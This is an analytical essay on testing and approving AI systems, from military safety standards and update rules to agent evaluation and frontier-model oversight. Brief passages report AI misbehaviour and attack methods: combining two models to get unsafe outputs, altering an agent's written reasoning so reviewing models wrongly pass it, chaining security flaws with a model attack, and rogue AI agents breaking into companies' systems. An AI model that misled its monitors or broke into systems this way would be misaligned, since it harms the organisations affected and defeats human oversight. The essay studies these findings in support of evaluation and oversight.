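In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A large commercial fleet could do so much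 faster, but it would be carrying passengers before the cars had been shown to be that safe.

Tests can demonstrate a lower hourly failure rate when a system only has to work occasionally. Suppose someone is on the track ahead of a given train once in 10,000 hours of running. If the camera detects the person in all 299 staged trials that resemble the real cases, the railway can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of people. That is at most one missed person per million hours, and a railway could finish the trials in a few weeks. The hourly rate depends on the 10,000-hour figure, which comes from the railway's records and could be wrong on a new line.

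To show that a system meets the lowest failure rates, engineers have to argue from its design. They separate components so that one fault cannot disable two of them, add backups and warnings, and limit the damage each part can do. For software too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, a planned process for finding errors in the requirements, design and code. The worse a malfunction would be, the more thorough the process has to be.

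This evidence makes errors less likely but does not measure how likely they are. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general industrial safety standard, IEC 61508, also recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate with statistical tests. A manufacturer's claim that an aircraft's software meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ therefore rests largely on engineering judgement.

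That judgement is even harder for neural networks. EASA reports that aviation's safety standards are leading some applicants to return to knowledge-based AI, in which people write the rules the system follows. A buyer who demands aviation's failure rates may therefore get knowledge-based AI instead of a neural network.

### What one accuracy figure hides

A failure rate also has to specify which failure it counts. Suppose a sensor on the patrol vehicle examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are hostile. It detects 95% of the hostile ones and raises a false alarm for 1% of the rest:

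- true alarms: 10 × 95% = 9.5
- false alarms: 990 × 1% = 9.9

Slightly more than half of the alarms are false, even though both rates sound good. The sensor's overall accuracy is 98.96%. A broken sensor that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate, because it would be right about the 990 harmless objects and wrong about the other 10.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common hostile objects are:

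| Hostile objects per 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 10 | 9% |

A test range tends to resemble the top row, because soldiers would learn very little from a night spent waiting for one intruder. A quiet depot is closer to the bottom row. Testers can measure the detection rate and the false-alarm rate on the range, but they have to recalculate the share of alarms that are real for each place the army will use the sensor.

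The maker can usually trade one error for the other by changing the sensor's alarm threshold. Suppose a more sensitive setting detects 99% of hostile objects but raises false alarms for 5% of the others. Among the same 1,000 objects, it detects 0.4 more hostile ones and raises 39.6 more false alarms, or 99 extra false alarms for each extra detection. That ratio may be acceptable if each alarm sends a guard to look at a screen, but it is far too high if each alarm fires a gun.

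### Does war justify a higher failure rate?

Many people who want faster military AI accept that it will fail more often than a civilian regulator would allow. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Soldiers already die because their present equipment does not protect them well enough.
2. A new system can save some of them even if it sometimes fails.
3. Testing delays those benefits, and the enemy keeps adapting in the meantime.
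4. Lower failure rates take much longer to demonstrate.
5. At some point, waiting for a lower failure rate therefore costs more lives than it saves.

Suppose an army loses 10 soldiers in every 1,000 patrols. A self-driving patrol vehicle would prevent four of those deaths but run over and kill one soldier. It would save three lives on balance, but no civilian regulator would tolerate a vehicle that killed somebody every 1,000 trips.

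Now suppose that another year of work would cut the accidents to a tenth, and that the army runs 1,000 patrols a year. Waiting would lose three lives during that year and then save 0.9 a year, so the army would have to use the vehicle for a little over three years to make up the loss. In a short war, the army should field the vehicle now. If the vehicle will serve for twenty years, the army should probably wait, unless it can improve the vehicle just as quickly while soldiers are using it.

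The U.S. military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, already allows some risk. It describes system safety as achieving acceptable risk within the constraints of effectiveness, time and cost. A 2026 U.S. Senate bill would make it Defense Department policy to maximise the use of AI "to the extent practicable" while maintaining human oversight and following weapon safety rules.

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, object to most of this argument. They reject the claim that an arms race with China makes haste necessary, and point out that the United States developed its methods for setting risk thresholds during a real arms race. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. He proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people.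 They argue that competition over AI does not require the country to abandon such limits, since the fear of Soviet weapons did not.

They also dispute that lower thresholds help the army. An unreliable or insecure system can endanger its own side, and an enemy can exploit its weaknesses. Military standards also influence civilian ones, so a low threshold accepted in wartime could spread to policing or power grids.

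Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risk and the public's institutions should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West's other main objection is that AI companies now do both, partly by redefining terms such as "safety case" so that their own tests appear to satisfy older standards.

This last objection is the strongest, since a company that sells a system should not also decide how many deaths are acceptable. The evidence that thresholds have fallen is weaker. The paper mostly concerns general-purpose models rather than narrow systems such as the camera, and it does not identify any American weapon whose numerical limit was lowered. MIL-STD-882E also never set a fixed limit on risk, because a senior enough official could always accept a high risk.

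Wartime urgency can justify accepting a higher failure rate, but only if the army knows what that rate is. If the patrol vehicle runs over five soldiers per 1,000 patrols instead of one, it kills more people than it saves. To show with 95% confidence that it kills fewer than four per 1,000, testers would need about 750 patrols without a death, though they could run many of these with dummies. For a less dangerous system, 16 trials without a failure are enough to show 90% reliability with 80% confidence. An army can run 16 trials in a few nights, so urgency is rarely a good reason to skip testing.

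### Who bears the harm

The patrol vehicle example also assumed that the people at risk were the people who benefited. If the vehicle runs over a villager instead of a soldier, saving three lives on balance is no longer enough to justify using it, because the villager gains nothing from a safer patrol.

In civil aviation, the people at risk are mostly passengers and crew, though the FAA also tells manufacturers to consider ground staff near the aircraft. Passengers choose to fly but cannot judge the software, so a public authority sets the limit for them. Lift passengers depend more on the manufacturer, because it makes the first judgement about the risk and earns money from the sale.

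Soldiers have less choice than either, since they cannot refuse to ride in the patrol vehicle. They have some say through the user representative, who comes from the command that will use the system and has a rank comparable to that of the official who accepts the risk. But only serious and high risks require the representative's agreement. A fatal accident that engineers rate as improbable is a medium risk, so the programme manager can accept it without asking the users.

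Civilians near a battlefield have no representative in this process. The 2012 standard already required engineers to consider hazards to the public, and a 2023 amendment added a definition of civilian harm (Hales, 2023, *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*). The amendment followed a Pentagon plan that called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. The changes Hales lists do not set a limit on civilian deaths or make anyone responsible for accepting the risk on civilians' behalf.

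The military risk chart probably excludes some harm, because the standard defines a mishap as unintentional. If the vehicle's gun kills a farmer mistaken for an intruder, the death is unintentional and the chart should cover it. If the camera misses a real intruder who then kills a guard, the killing is intentional, so the chart probably doesn't cover it. The camera's miss rate would instead appear in the operational test report as a lack of effectiveness, and no official would have to sign for it as a safety risk.

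When a sensor controls a gun, missed attackers mostly harm soldiers, while false alarms mostly harm civilians. An army that adjusts the sensor only to protect its own troops would therefore choose the more sensitive setting, which produces 99 extra false alarms for each extra detection. On the railway, the more sensitive setting would delay passengers and might save someone on the track.

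## When the approved system changes or has no single purpose

An approval covers one version of a system for one use. Suppose a company makes a network that finds people in images and sells it in four products: the depot camera, the lift door camera, a camera that checks whether a helicopter's landing site is clear, and a fall detector for hospital wards. Customers complain that it misses people in poor light, so the company retrains it on 30,000 night-time images and compares the share of people each version finds:

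| | Good light | Poor light |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 98% | 80% |
| Version 2 | 97% | 92% |

If a share *s* of a site's images are in poor light, version 2 finds more people overall when

**0.97(1 − *s*) + 0.92*s* > 0.98(1 − *s*) + 0.80*s***

This holds when *s* is above about 7.7%. A buyer should want the update for a depot that is dark half the time, but not for a lobby where the lights are always on.

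The scores also don't show which people each version finds. In 1,000 well-lit images with one person each, version 2 might find 12 of the 20 people that version 1 missed, but miss 22 that version 1 found. Those 22 might all be wearing reflective jackets, and an assessor couldn't tell that from the new score of 97% alone.

### One update under four sets of rules

| Rules | Product | What version 2 needs | Who makes the first decision |
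|---|---|---|---|
| US military | Depot camera | Whatever retests the programme's own criteria call for | Programme manager |
| AI Act | Lift door camera | A new conformity assessment, if the change is a "substantial modification" | Supplier |
| EU aviation | Helicopter camera | Approval as a change to a certified design | Manufacturer, under EASA's rules |
| US medical devices | Fall detector | No new application, if it meets a plan that the regulator approved earlier | Maker |

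For the depot camera, the programme manager has already listed what would trigger new tests. Under the Department of Defense manual, test plans must also state how often the maker trains the network, which tests to repeat afterwards, and how changes in performance relate to earlier results. Testers have to automate as much of this as possible, so they could probably run the old and new versions on the independent test dataset overnight. The monitoring plan also covers changes in the environment, so a new row of trees could lead to a retest even if the camera stays the same. But the manual does not define how big a change must be to trigger a retest. The programme manager writes those criteria, and may be keen to get the update into service.

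A newer software instruction took effect in September 2026. It requires parts of the department to check an AI capability's performance benchmarks before deployment and monitor them continuously afterwards, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026).

Under the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the supplier did not plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The lift supplier therefore has good reason to describe future retraining in its original documents. If it doesn't, it has to judge whether a drop from 98% to 97% in good light affects compliance, which is hard because the Act sets no accuracy level. It would at least have to correct the accuracy figures in the instructions for use. The rule also covers customers, so a building owner who substantially modifies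 the camera by retraining it takes over the supplier's legal duties.

Aviation has the strictest approach. EASA's concept paper covers only networks that stop learning before approval, so every helicopter of the type flies with the same frozen parameters. An updated network counts as a change to the certified design. EASA lets approved companies sign off minor changes themselves, but a change to a network that pilots rely on to avoid landing on people would probably count as major. The manufacturer would then have to show again that its data, training and installation meet the rules. Freezing keeps the test evidence valid for longer, since the network in the air is the one the engineers tested. However, pilots may fly for months with a camera that misses 20% of people in poor light after the maker has built a better one.

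### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some changes before the maker has made them. Congress confirmed this power in 2022. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. For the fall detector, if it is sold as a medical device, the plan might contain:

- **Planned changes:** retraining on new images from hospital wards, for the same cameras and the same purpose.
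- **Method:** at least 5,000 new images, a separate test set, and a rule that the detection rate may not fall by more than half a percentage point in any lighting.
- **Impact assessment:** the risks of retraining, and how the tests control them.

Version 2 would fail under this plan because it loses one point in good light. If the plan allowed a loss of two points, the maker could install version 2 without another application.

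Fixing the rule in advance stops the maker from choosing a flattering measure after seeing the results. But the maker still runs the tests, and the plan covers only the changes the maker foresaw. To make the detector recognise seizures as well, the maker would have to go back to the FDA.

### Models with no single purpose

All four sets of rules work only if someone can state what the system is for. That is becoming harder for the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, an AI-powered command-and-control system that every US combatant command uses to analyse intelligence and operations data. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), its uses now extend to logistics, readiness, supply chains and budgets, and it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. A test showing that Maven can summarise a budget is weak evidence that it can rank targets.

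The Department of Defense manual on AI testing does not cover the kind of AI that makes general-purpose systems possible. It excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and "other advanced types of AI", though the department promises to update it when test procedures for them mature. The exclusion is slightly inconsistent with the rest of the manual, which lists hallucinations among the things that could push a system outside its expected limits. The department's general rules on operational testing still apply to generative AI, but the AI-specific parts of the manual, such as the independent test dataset, do not.

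The exclusion had a reasonable basis in 2024 because the manual measures accuracy as the percentage of correct answers, and a battle plan has no single correct answer. The update may come as part of a larger revision, since DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, promises in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) to "reexamine and overhaul" test policy, guidance and manuals. But an office that has lost about half its civilian posts has to help write the new procedures.

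The AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from high-risk systems. Since August 2025, the maker of a new model has had to document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its maker must then also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, secure the model and evaluate it, including with adversarial tests. None of this involves a conformity assessment, a notified body or a CE mark. The European Commission supervises the makers directly and can fine them.

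Conformity assessment applies again when somebody gives the model a high-risk purpose. If a recruitment firm builds a tool on a general-purpose model to rank job applicants, the firm becomes the supplier of a high-risk system and has to assess it. When the model's maker releases a new version and switches off the old one, the tool changes without the firm doing anything. The firm can protect itself with a contract that keeps the old version running while the firm tests the new one.

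### Thirty days from release

Unlike aviation, which freezes its models, the Pentagon wants to adopt new ones quickly. Its January 2026 AI strategy memo (Department of War, 2026) directs the department's AI office to set up a schedule with suppliers so that the department can put new models into use within 30 days of their public release. This target sets how quickly the department must be able to deploy a new model, but does not strictly require it to deploy every one. The strategy also makes this speed a "primary procurement criterion", so a supplier that cannot keep up could lose business.

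The White House memorandum of June 2026 supports the same aim but does not include the number. It calls for making the most advanced models available "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that staff get the models the public already has.

In practice, the department has been slower. In December 2025 it announced GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its roughly three million staff access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials promised other models would soon follow. In June, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (Kelley and Konkel, 2026) gave a new date for OpenAI's model. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August, nearly nine months after the portal was announced. Later versions could be added much faster, because the suppliers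 have been through the approval process once.

### What the department has tested

Most of the publicly known testing concerns security. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that ChatGPT joined the portal after "months of security testing". Both new models cleared Impact Level 5, the department's standard for cloud services that handle sensitive but unclassified data. Clearing that level shows that an outsider would find it hard to steal a soldier's prompts, but it does not measure whether the models' answers are correct.

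Some tests have examined the models' answers. In a pilot that the department reported in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions, and reported over 800 possible weaknesses and biases. This is a good way to test a general-purpose model, because the testers did the work that the model was supposed to help with. But a count of weaknesses doesn't show how often the models fail, and the two medical tasks are a tiny part of what the department now does with these models.

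The department also tested new versions of Claude before using them, but does not appear to have published the results. In June 2026 it launched Agent Network, a system of AI agents that searches intelligence and operational data and offers commanders options. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" of the system.

Responsibility for testing has also shifted. Under the Biden administration, NIST, a civilian agency, tested frontier models with their makers' voluntary cooperation. The June memorandum brings this testing into the national security agencies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Those agencies know much more about military tasks than NIST does, but they can classify what they find.

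### For and against the deadline

The strategy mainly argues that models improve so quickly that a careful buyer always ends up with an old one. It describes new models as smarter and more robust, so a delay leaves soldiers with a version whose faults the maker may already have fixed. An enemy can also use a public model on the day of its release. The strategy openly accepts the risk of moving quickly, stating that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

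Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support faster adoption but argue that the department has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026 it went from one approved supplier of frontier models on its most classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluation staff or infrastructure. They also warn that haste can defeat its own purpose, because soldiers stop using a model whose failures surprise them. (They trace the one-month deadline to the June memorandum as well, but its text contains no such deadline.)

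Kane and Chaudhry write that US Central Command used Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. Their evidence on reliability is weaker. They cite an April 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those figures describe much older models, and the benchmark tests recall, while a military system can give the model documents.

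Thirty days may be enough for a useful test if the testers prepare before the model arrives. Suppose the department picks 50 common tasks and writes 299 test cases for each, enough to show 99% reliability with 95% confidence if the model makes no mistakes. If an expert needs five minutes to check each of the 14,950 answers, the work would take about 1,250 hours, which eight experts could finish in four weeks. With three suppliers that each release a model every two months, the department would need about twelve experts all year, a small team for an organisation of three million people.

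The strategy sets the same deadline for every use, which makes less sense when the consequences of a mistake vary. Staff on GenAI.mil can use ChatGPT to fill in travel forms, where a mistake wastes someone's afternoon. When a model helps choose targets, a mistake can kill people, and testing the model on 50 routine tasks would reveal little about that risk.

### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

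Checking answers one at a time works even less well for agents, which are language models with memory and tools that carry out many steps towards a goal. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing military test methods can cope with them. They screened 26 documents, mainly American, British and NATO ones, and extracted 240 test practices. For each method they worked out what it takes for granted about the system under test, which gave them eight assumptions:

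| What existing tests assume | What an agent may do |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each | Invent new sequences of actions |
| Testers know in advance what inputs it will get | Choose which sensors and databases to consult |
| The set of connected systems is fixed | Gain new tools and subagents after approval |
| Repeated trials come from one stable process | Turn a small early difference into a different plan |
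| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Change as its memory fills, with no new version |
| The objective stays fixed | Reorder its own priorities |
| Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Pass free text between subagents that nobody specified |
| A person can supervise it | Act faster than the person can follow |

One of their examples shows why the first assumption matters. An agent proposes to move a maintenance unit between two support areas. It also proposes to move the unit protecting the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A tester who sorts actions by type would put both under "reassign a unit", test the harmless one and miss the dangerous one.

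Small error rates also matter much more in long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors are independent and never corrected, it completes a 50-step task without an error only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Real errors are rarely independent, since each step starts from the results of the last one. An agent might detect and correct a mistake, or it might base later steps on it.

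The review is useful for deciding where to look for problems, but Richard and colleagues did not test any agents. They inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of agents and of test methods, so the study cannot show how often an assumption fails in practice or whether the failure matters for a particular system. It relies on public documents, so classified programmes may already have solutions that it does not cover. The researchers found the dozen experts they interviewed through personal contacts. Richard and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

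### A change of watch at sea

In one of the study's scenarios, an agent combines radar, aircraft, sonar and allied reports into a shared map for a group of warships. It keeps its conclusions from one watch to the next, so each new officer starts with a current picture.

Suppose that at 22:00 the agent picks up a weak radar contact. Fishing boats often work in that area, so it stores the contact as a fishing boat. At midnight a new officer takes over and sees the label, with no sign that it is a guess. At 01:00 the contact turns towards the ships. It is still stored as a fishing boat, so the agent points its sensors elsewhere.

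Nobody has updated the software, so no rule based on declared changes would trigger a retest. But testers approved the agent with an empty memory, and its memory is no longer empty. The navy could freeze the memory, as aviation freezes its networks, but then the agent could not do the job the navy bought it for.

The study suggests methods for three parts of this problem. Applied to the ships, they might work like this:

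1. **Detect the change.** Testers keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give it the same sensor data. Suppose two runs of the frozen copy label 10% of contacts differently by chance. On 200 contacts that is 20 differences, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the agent at sea differs from the copy on 24 contacts, that could easily be chance. If it differs on 60, its behaviour has almost certainly changed.
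2. **Find the cause.** The logs show which memories the agent used. Testers delete "fishing boat" from a second copy and run it again. If that copy now points a sensor at the contact, the memory was responsible.
3. **Correct it.** The officer marks the label as unconfirmed. The correction has to reach every summary, allied map and plan that relied on the label before the contact reaches the ships.

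The first step assumes that contacts are independent, but one bad memory can affect many labels at once, so the threshold would need to be based on real data. The second depends on the agent recording where each memory came from, which few deployed systems do. The third is probably the hardest in combat, because the wrong label keeps spreading while the agent tracks down the copies.

### Ten narrower claims

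Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable in command and control". They propose ten narrower claims for an assurance case and assess what could support each:

| Claim | Possible evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has a limited mission | Scenarios that cover a written set of conditions, as for self-driving cars | A battlefield is harder to describe than a road |
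| Testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks fine | Step-by-step review, sometimes by another model | An agent's written reasoning can mislead the reviewing model |
| Software checks dangerous actions first | Written rules that block a forbidden action | A commander's goal is vaguer than a rule |
| Testers can tell real change from chance | Repeated runs of the same task | A baseline that keeps updating can hide slow change |
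| Testers can find what caused a change | Logs, replays and edited memories | Records are often incomplete |
| Corrections arrive in time | Tracing everything that relied on the error | Damage builds up meanwhile |
| Confidence in single agents carries over to the team | Attacks and tests on the whole team | Tests cover only the chosen scenarios |
| Testers can examine messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages | Standard message formats are still new |
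| Testers can trace a failure to its source | Planted faults | Checks can miss well-formed but false content |
| Testers can spot unexpected group behaviour | Monitoring of how agents coordinate | Nobody has validated the alarm thresholds |

A 2024 experiment by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt supports the claim about teams. An attacker who combined two models got unsafe results 43% of the time, although each model alone complied less than 3% of the time. The attacker chose the combination, so an ordinary team of military agents might be much safer, but testing the two models separately would have missed the problem.

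The weakness of reviewing models matters just as much, because human experts cannot read every step of every run. In another experiment the study cites, researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but left its actions the same. This raised the rate at which reviewing models wrongly passed the agent by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend using these models to explore and sort results rather than to certify systems.

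The ten claims leave out supervision. Richard and colleagues list it among the eight assumptions but do not assess how to restore it, because that would require experiments with human operators. This is a serious gap for command and control, where people usually answer doubts about an agent by saying that an officer will check its work. An officer may approve nearly every recommendation because the agent is very good or because the officer has stopped reading them, so a high approval rate alone does not show that the work is being checked.

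### Evidence with an expiry date

Because tests cannot remove all uncertainty, the study proposes that evidence should expire under stated conditions and that a named owner should take responsibility for the remaining risk. Approval would become a continuing decision. The study does not set numbers, but the warships' agent, for example, might lose its approval after 30 days at sea, when it gains a new data source, or when it differs from its frozen copy on more than 35 of 200 contacts. It would then return to its approved state or stop directing sensors until someone retested it.

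This goes further than existing rules. AI Act certificates expire, but only after four or five years, and an agent's memory can change its behaviour in a week. An FDA-style plan is closer because it sets the test before the change happens. But the maker of a fall detector decides when to retrain it, and an agent's memory changes every time someone uses it. The expiry conditions therefore have to depend on how the agent behaves as well as on what its maker does.

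An approval could also expire in the middle of a battle. The navy could let a commander extend it, just as a senior official can accept a high safety risk. But if commanders extended it every time, the expiry date would have no effect, so someone outside the chain of command would need to count the extensions.

The hardest part is deciding how much change to allow. If the limit for the warships' agent is 25 differences instead of 35, chance alone would exceed it about one time in ten, and crews would soon learn to ignore it. With a limit of 60, the agent could mislabel dozens of ships before anyone had to check. Richard and colleagues list how to set this limit as a main unresolved question, and answering it would require records from agents in service.

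## What frontier AI oversight could borrow

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The rules for releasing one are much looser than the rules for fielding an armoured vehicle or selling a lift. In December 2026 there are four main kinds of oversight:

| Kind of oversight | What happens | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' safety frameworks | Each company tests its own models for dangerous abilities and decides which safeguards they need | Mostly not, though California makes large developers publish a framework and follow it |
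| Government testing institutes | British and American specialists test some models, often before release | No |
| EU code of practice | Companies that sign it agree how they will meet the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Signing is optional, but the Act's rules are binding |
| White House accord | Six companies promise internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No |

SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord in September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem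 Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The deadline for hiring them is also a month before the deadline for the minimum standards they would audit.

The American testing institute is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

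A separate federal process began with an executive order in June 2026. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the National Security Agency (NSA) selects with a classified test of hacking ability. The government then asks for up to 30 days' access to a model before the company gives it to its first outside partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but the White House shortened the period after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Officials finished the framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026).

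The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers plans from Congress, the states, the executive branch and industry to strengthen outside checks. One of the most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan discussion draft from June. In July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill drawn from it, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Neither appears to have become law.

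### Test data the developer never sees

The military's case for an independent test dataset is even stronger for language models, because they learn from much of the internet, including published tests and their answers. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than 1,000 new problems in the style of a popular school mathematics test. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, though the leading ones did about equally well on both. NIST now offers a similar test through a platform, announced in July 2026, that grades models on "exclusive data" (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

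Keeping the test data hidden is harder with a frontier model than with a camera. Army testers run the depot camera's network on their own computer, but a frontier model usually runs on its maker's computers, so the maker receives every question the testers ask. Testers could use each question only once, but a set of 3,000 questions used 500 at a time would run out after six tests. Running the model on secure government computers would be better. Hidden questions still don't help if the model can recognise a test, so some of them should come from real use.

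### Full access for testers

An army gets access to a network's parameters by writing it into the purchase contract, but a government that wants to protect the public from a model it isn't buying needs either the company's permission or a law to get that access.

Testing with the developer's permission has sometimes worked well. In 2025 CAISSI's predecessor found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. OpenAI's engineers first thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack on the model itself and got past those protections about half the time. OpenAI, which published this account, fixed the flaws within one business day. Someone who tested only the model or only the ordinary software would probably have missed the attack.

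The main reason to refuse testers access to a model's parameters is the risk of theft. Each person with access gives foreign spies another way to reach the parameters, and a thief could remove the model's safeguards. Testers can reduce this risk by working in the company's buildings, and any government computer that holds a copy would need protection as good as the company's. The House draft tries to balance access and security. It would require large developers to give auditors unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Developers could impose narrow security limits, but the auditor's report would have to describe any that mattered.

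### Attackers with intelligence briefings

Intelligence agencies can help military testers because they study the enemy's weapons and methods. They also know a lot about some threats to frontier models, such as foreign hackers who want to steal parameters. They know less about individuals who misuse a model on their own, and they have no intelligence on what a new model might do by itself. The AI agents that broke into companies' systems in 2026 are an example of this last threat, so their briefings would cover only part of the problem.

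The June order already gives the NSA a central role. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. The NSA also hacks foreign computers, so it may have its own uses for early access to the models.

The Federation proposes a remedy borrowed from defense, in which the Department of Defense would name some federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The assessors would be independent of developers, but not of the Department of Defense, which also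 buys the models.

### Tests with ordinary users

An operational test needs typical users. A frontier model has none, but testers can pick the users who matter for a particular harm. Companies and researchers have tried this with biological weapons:

- In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial with 100 biologists and biology students. Those who had GPT-4 as well as the internet scored slightly higher on questions about creating a biological threat, but the difference could have been chance.
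- In a small trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those with only the internet scored 25%.
- Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues put 153 novices in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. About 5% of those with AI models and 7% of those with only the internet completed the main series of tasks.

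The trials differ too much to compare directly, but they suggest that a model can improve someone's written plan without making them much better at laboratory work, which only the third trial could have shown.

Such trials take months, and by December 2026 all these models were badly out of date. A developer could reasonably complain that its model would be obsolete before the test ended. Testers should therefore run a few large trials and use them to check quicker tests. If a written test predicts laboratory results for three generations of models, testers can put some trust in it for the fourth; otherwise, they should stop using it.

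### A named person who accepts the risk

Military risk acceptance works because a named official is accountable for the result and, for the more serious risks, needs the users' agreement. An AI company's chief executive could also sign to accept a model's risks, but most of the people a misused model might harm are neither customers nor shareholders.

Under the House draft, the auditor's lead partner would certify that the audit report is accurate, omits nothing material and comes from a firm without conflicts of interest. The partner would then be answerable for the evidence, but a public official could also sign, so that someone is answerable for the risk. Chauncey Starr would probably have approved, since, according to Khlaaf and Myers West, he saw experts in decision-making posts as a mark of autocracy.

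Such an official might refuse too often, because the public would blame them for a disaster but never thank them for a useful model. It would help to let the company go ahead if the official didn't object in writing within, say, five days. The arrangement also needs some trust in the government. Horowitz, in the Council on Foreign Relations assessment of the June memorandum, warns that human accountability works only if the people who enforce it respect institutional checks.

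### An office that reports to Congress

The Pentagon's test office is useful because it is independent of the service that wants the weapon, and because Congress can withhold money after a bad report. A test office for frontier AI could be independent of the companies it tests, but Congress mostly couldn't withhold their money, since companies pay for their own models. Congress could still pass laws, and publishing test results would put some pressure on companies. The federal road safety agency, for example, publishes its crash test results.

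The administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). ABC News reports that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to please the industry, while supporters think CAISI might gain influence and money.

The House draft would write the centre into law, inside the Commerce Department, and have its director report to Congress every year from 2028. Unlike the Pentagon's test director, who names the weapon in question, the centre's director could include only anonymised and aggregated information about safety incidents, so Congress might learn how many times safeguards had failed but not whose.

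Legal independence didn't protect the Pentagon office from staff cuts, but the law did preserve the office's duty to report on major weapons. A centre without such a law can stop publishing whenever its superiors want it to.

### Scrutiny scaled to severity

Aviation engineers can work out what happens if a runway camera fails and decide how much testing it needs. Nobody can do this as well for a model with so many possible uses, so lawmakers mostly go by computing power or the size of the developer instead. The House draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its audits apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The FRONTIER Act also sets duties by the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Laws in California, New York and Illinois use computing power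 to decide which models they cover, according to ML Strategies.

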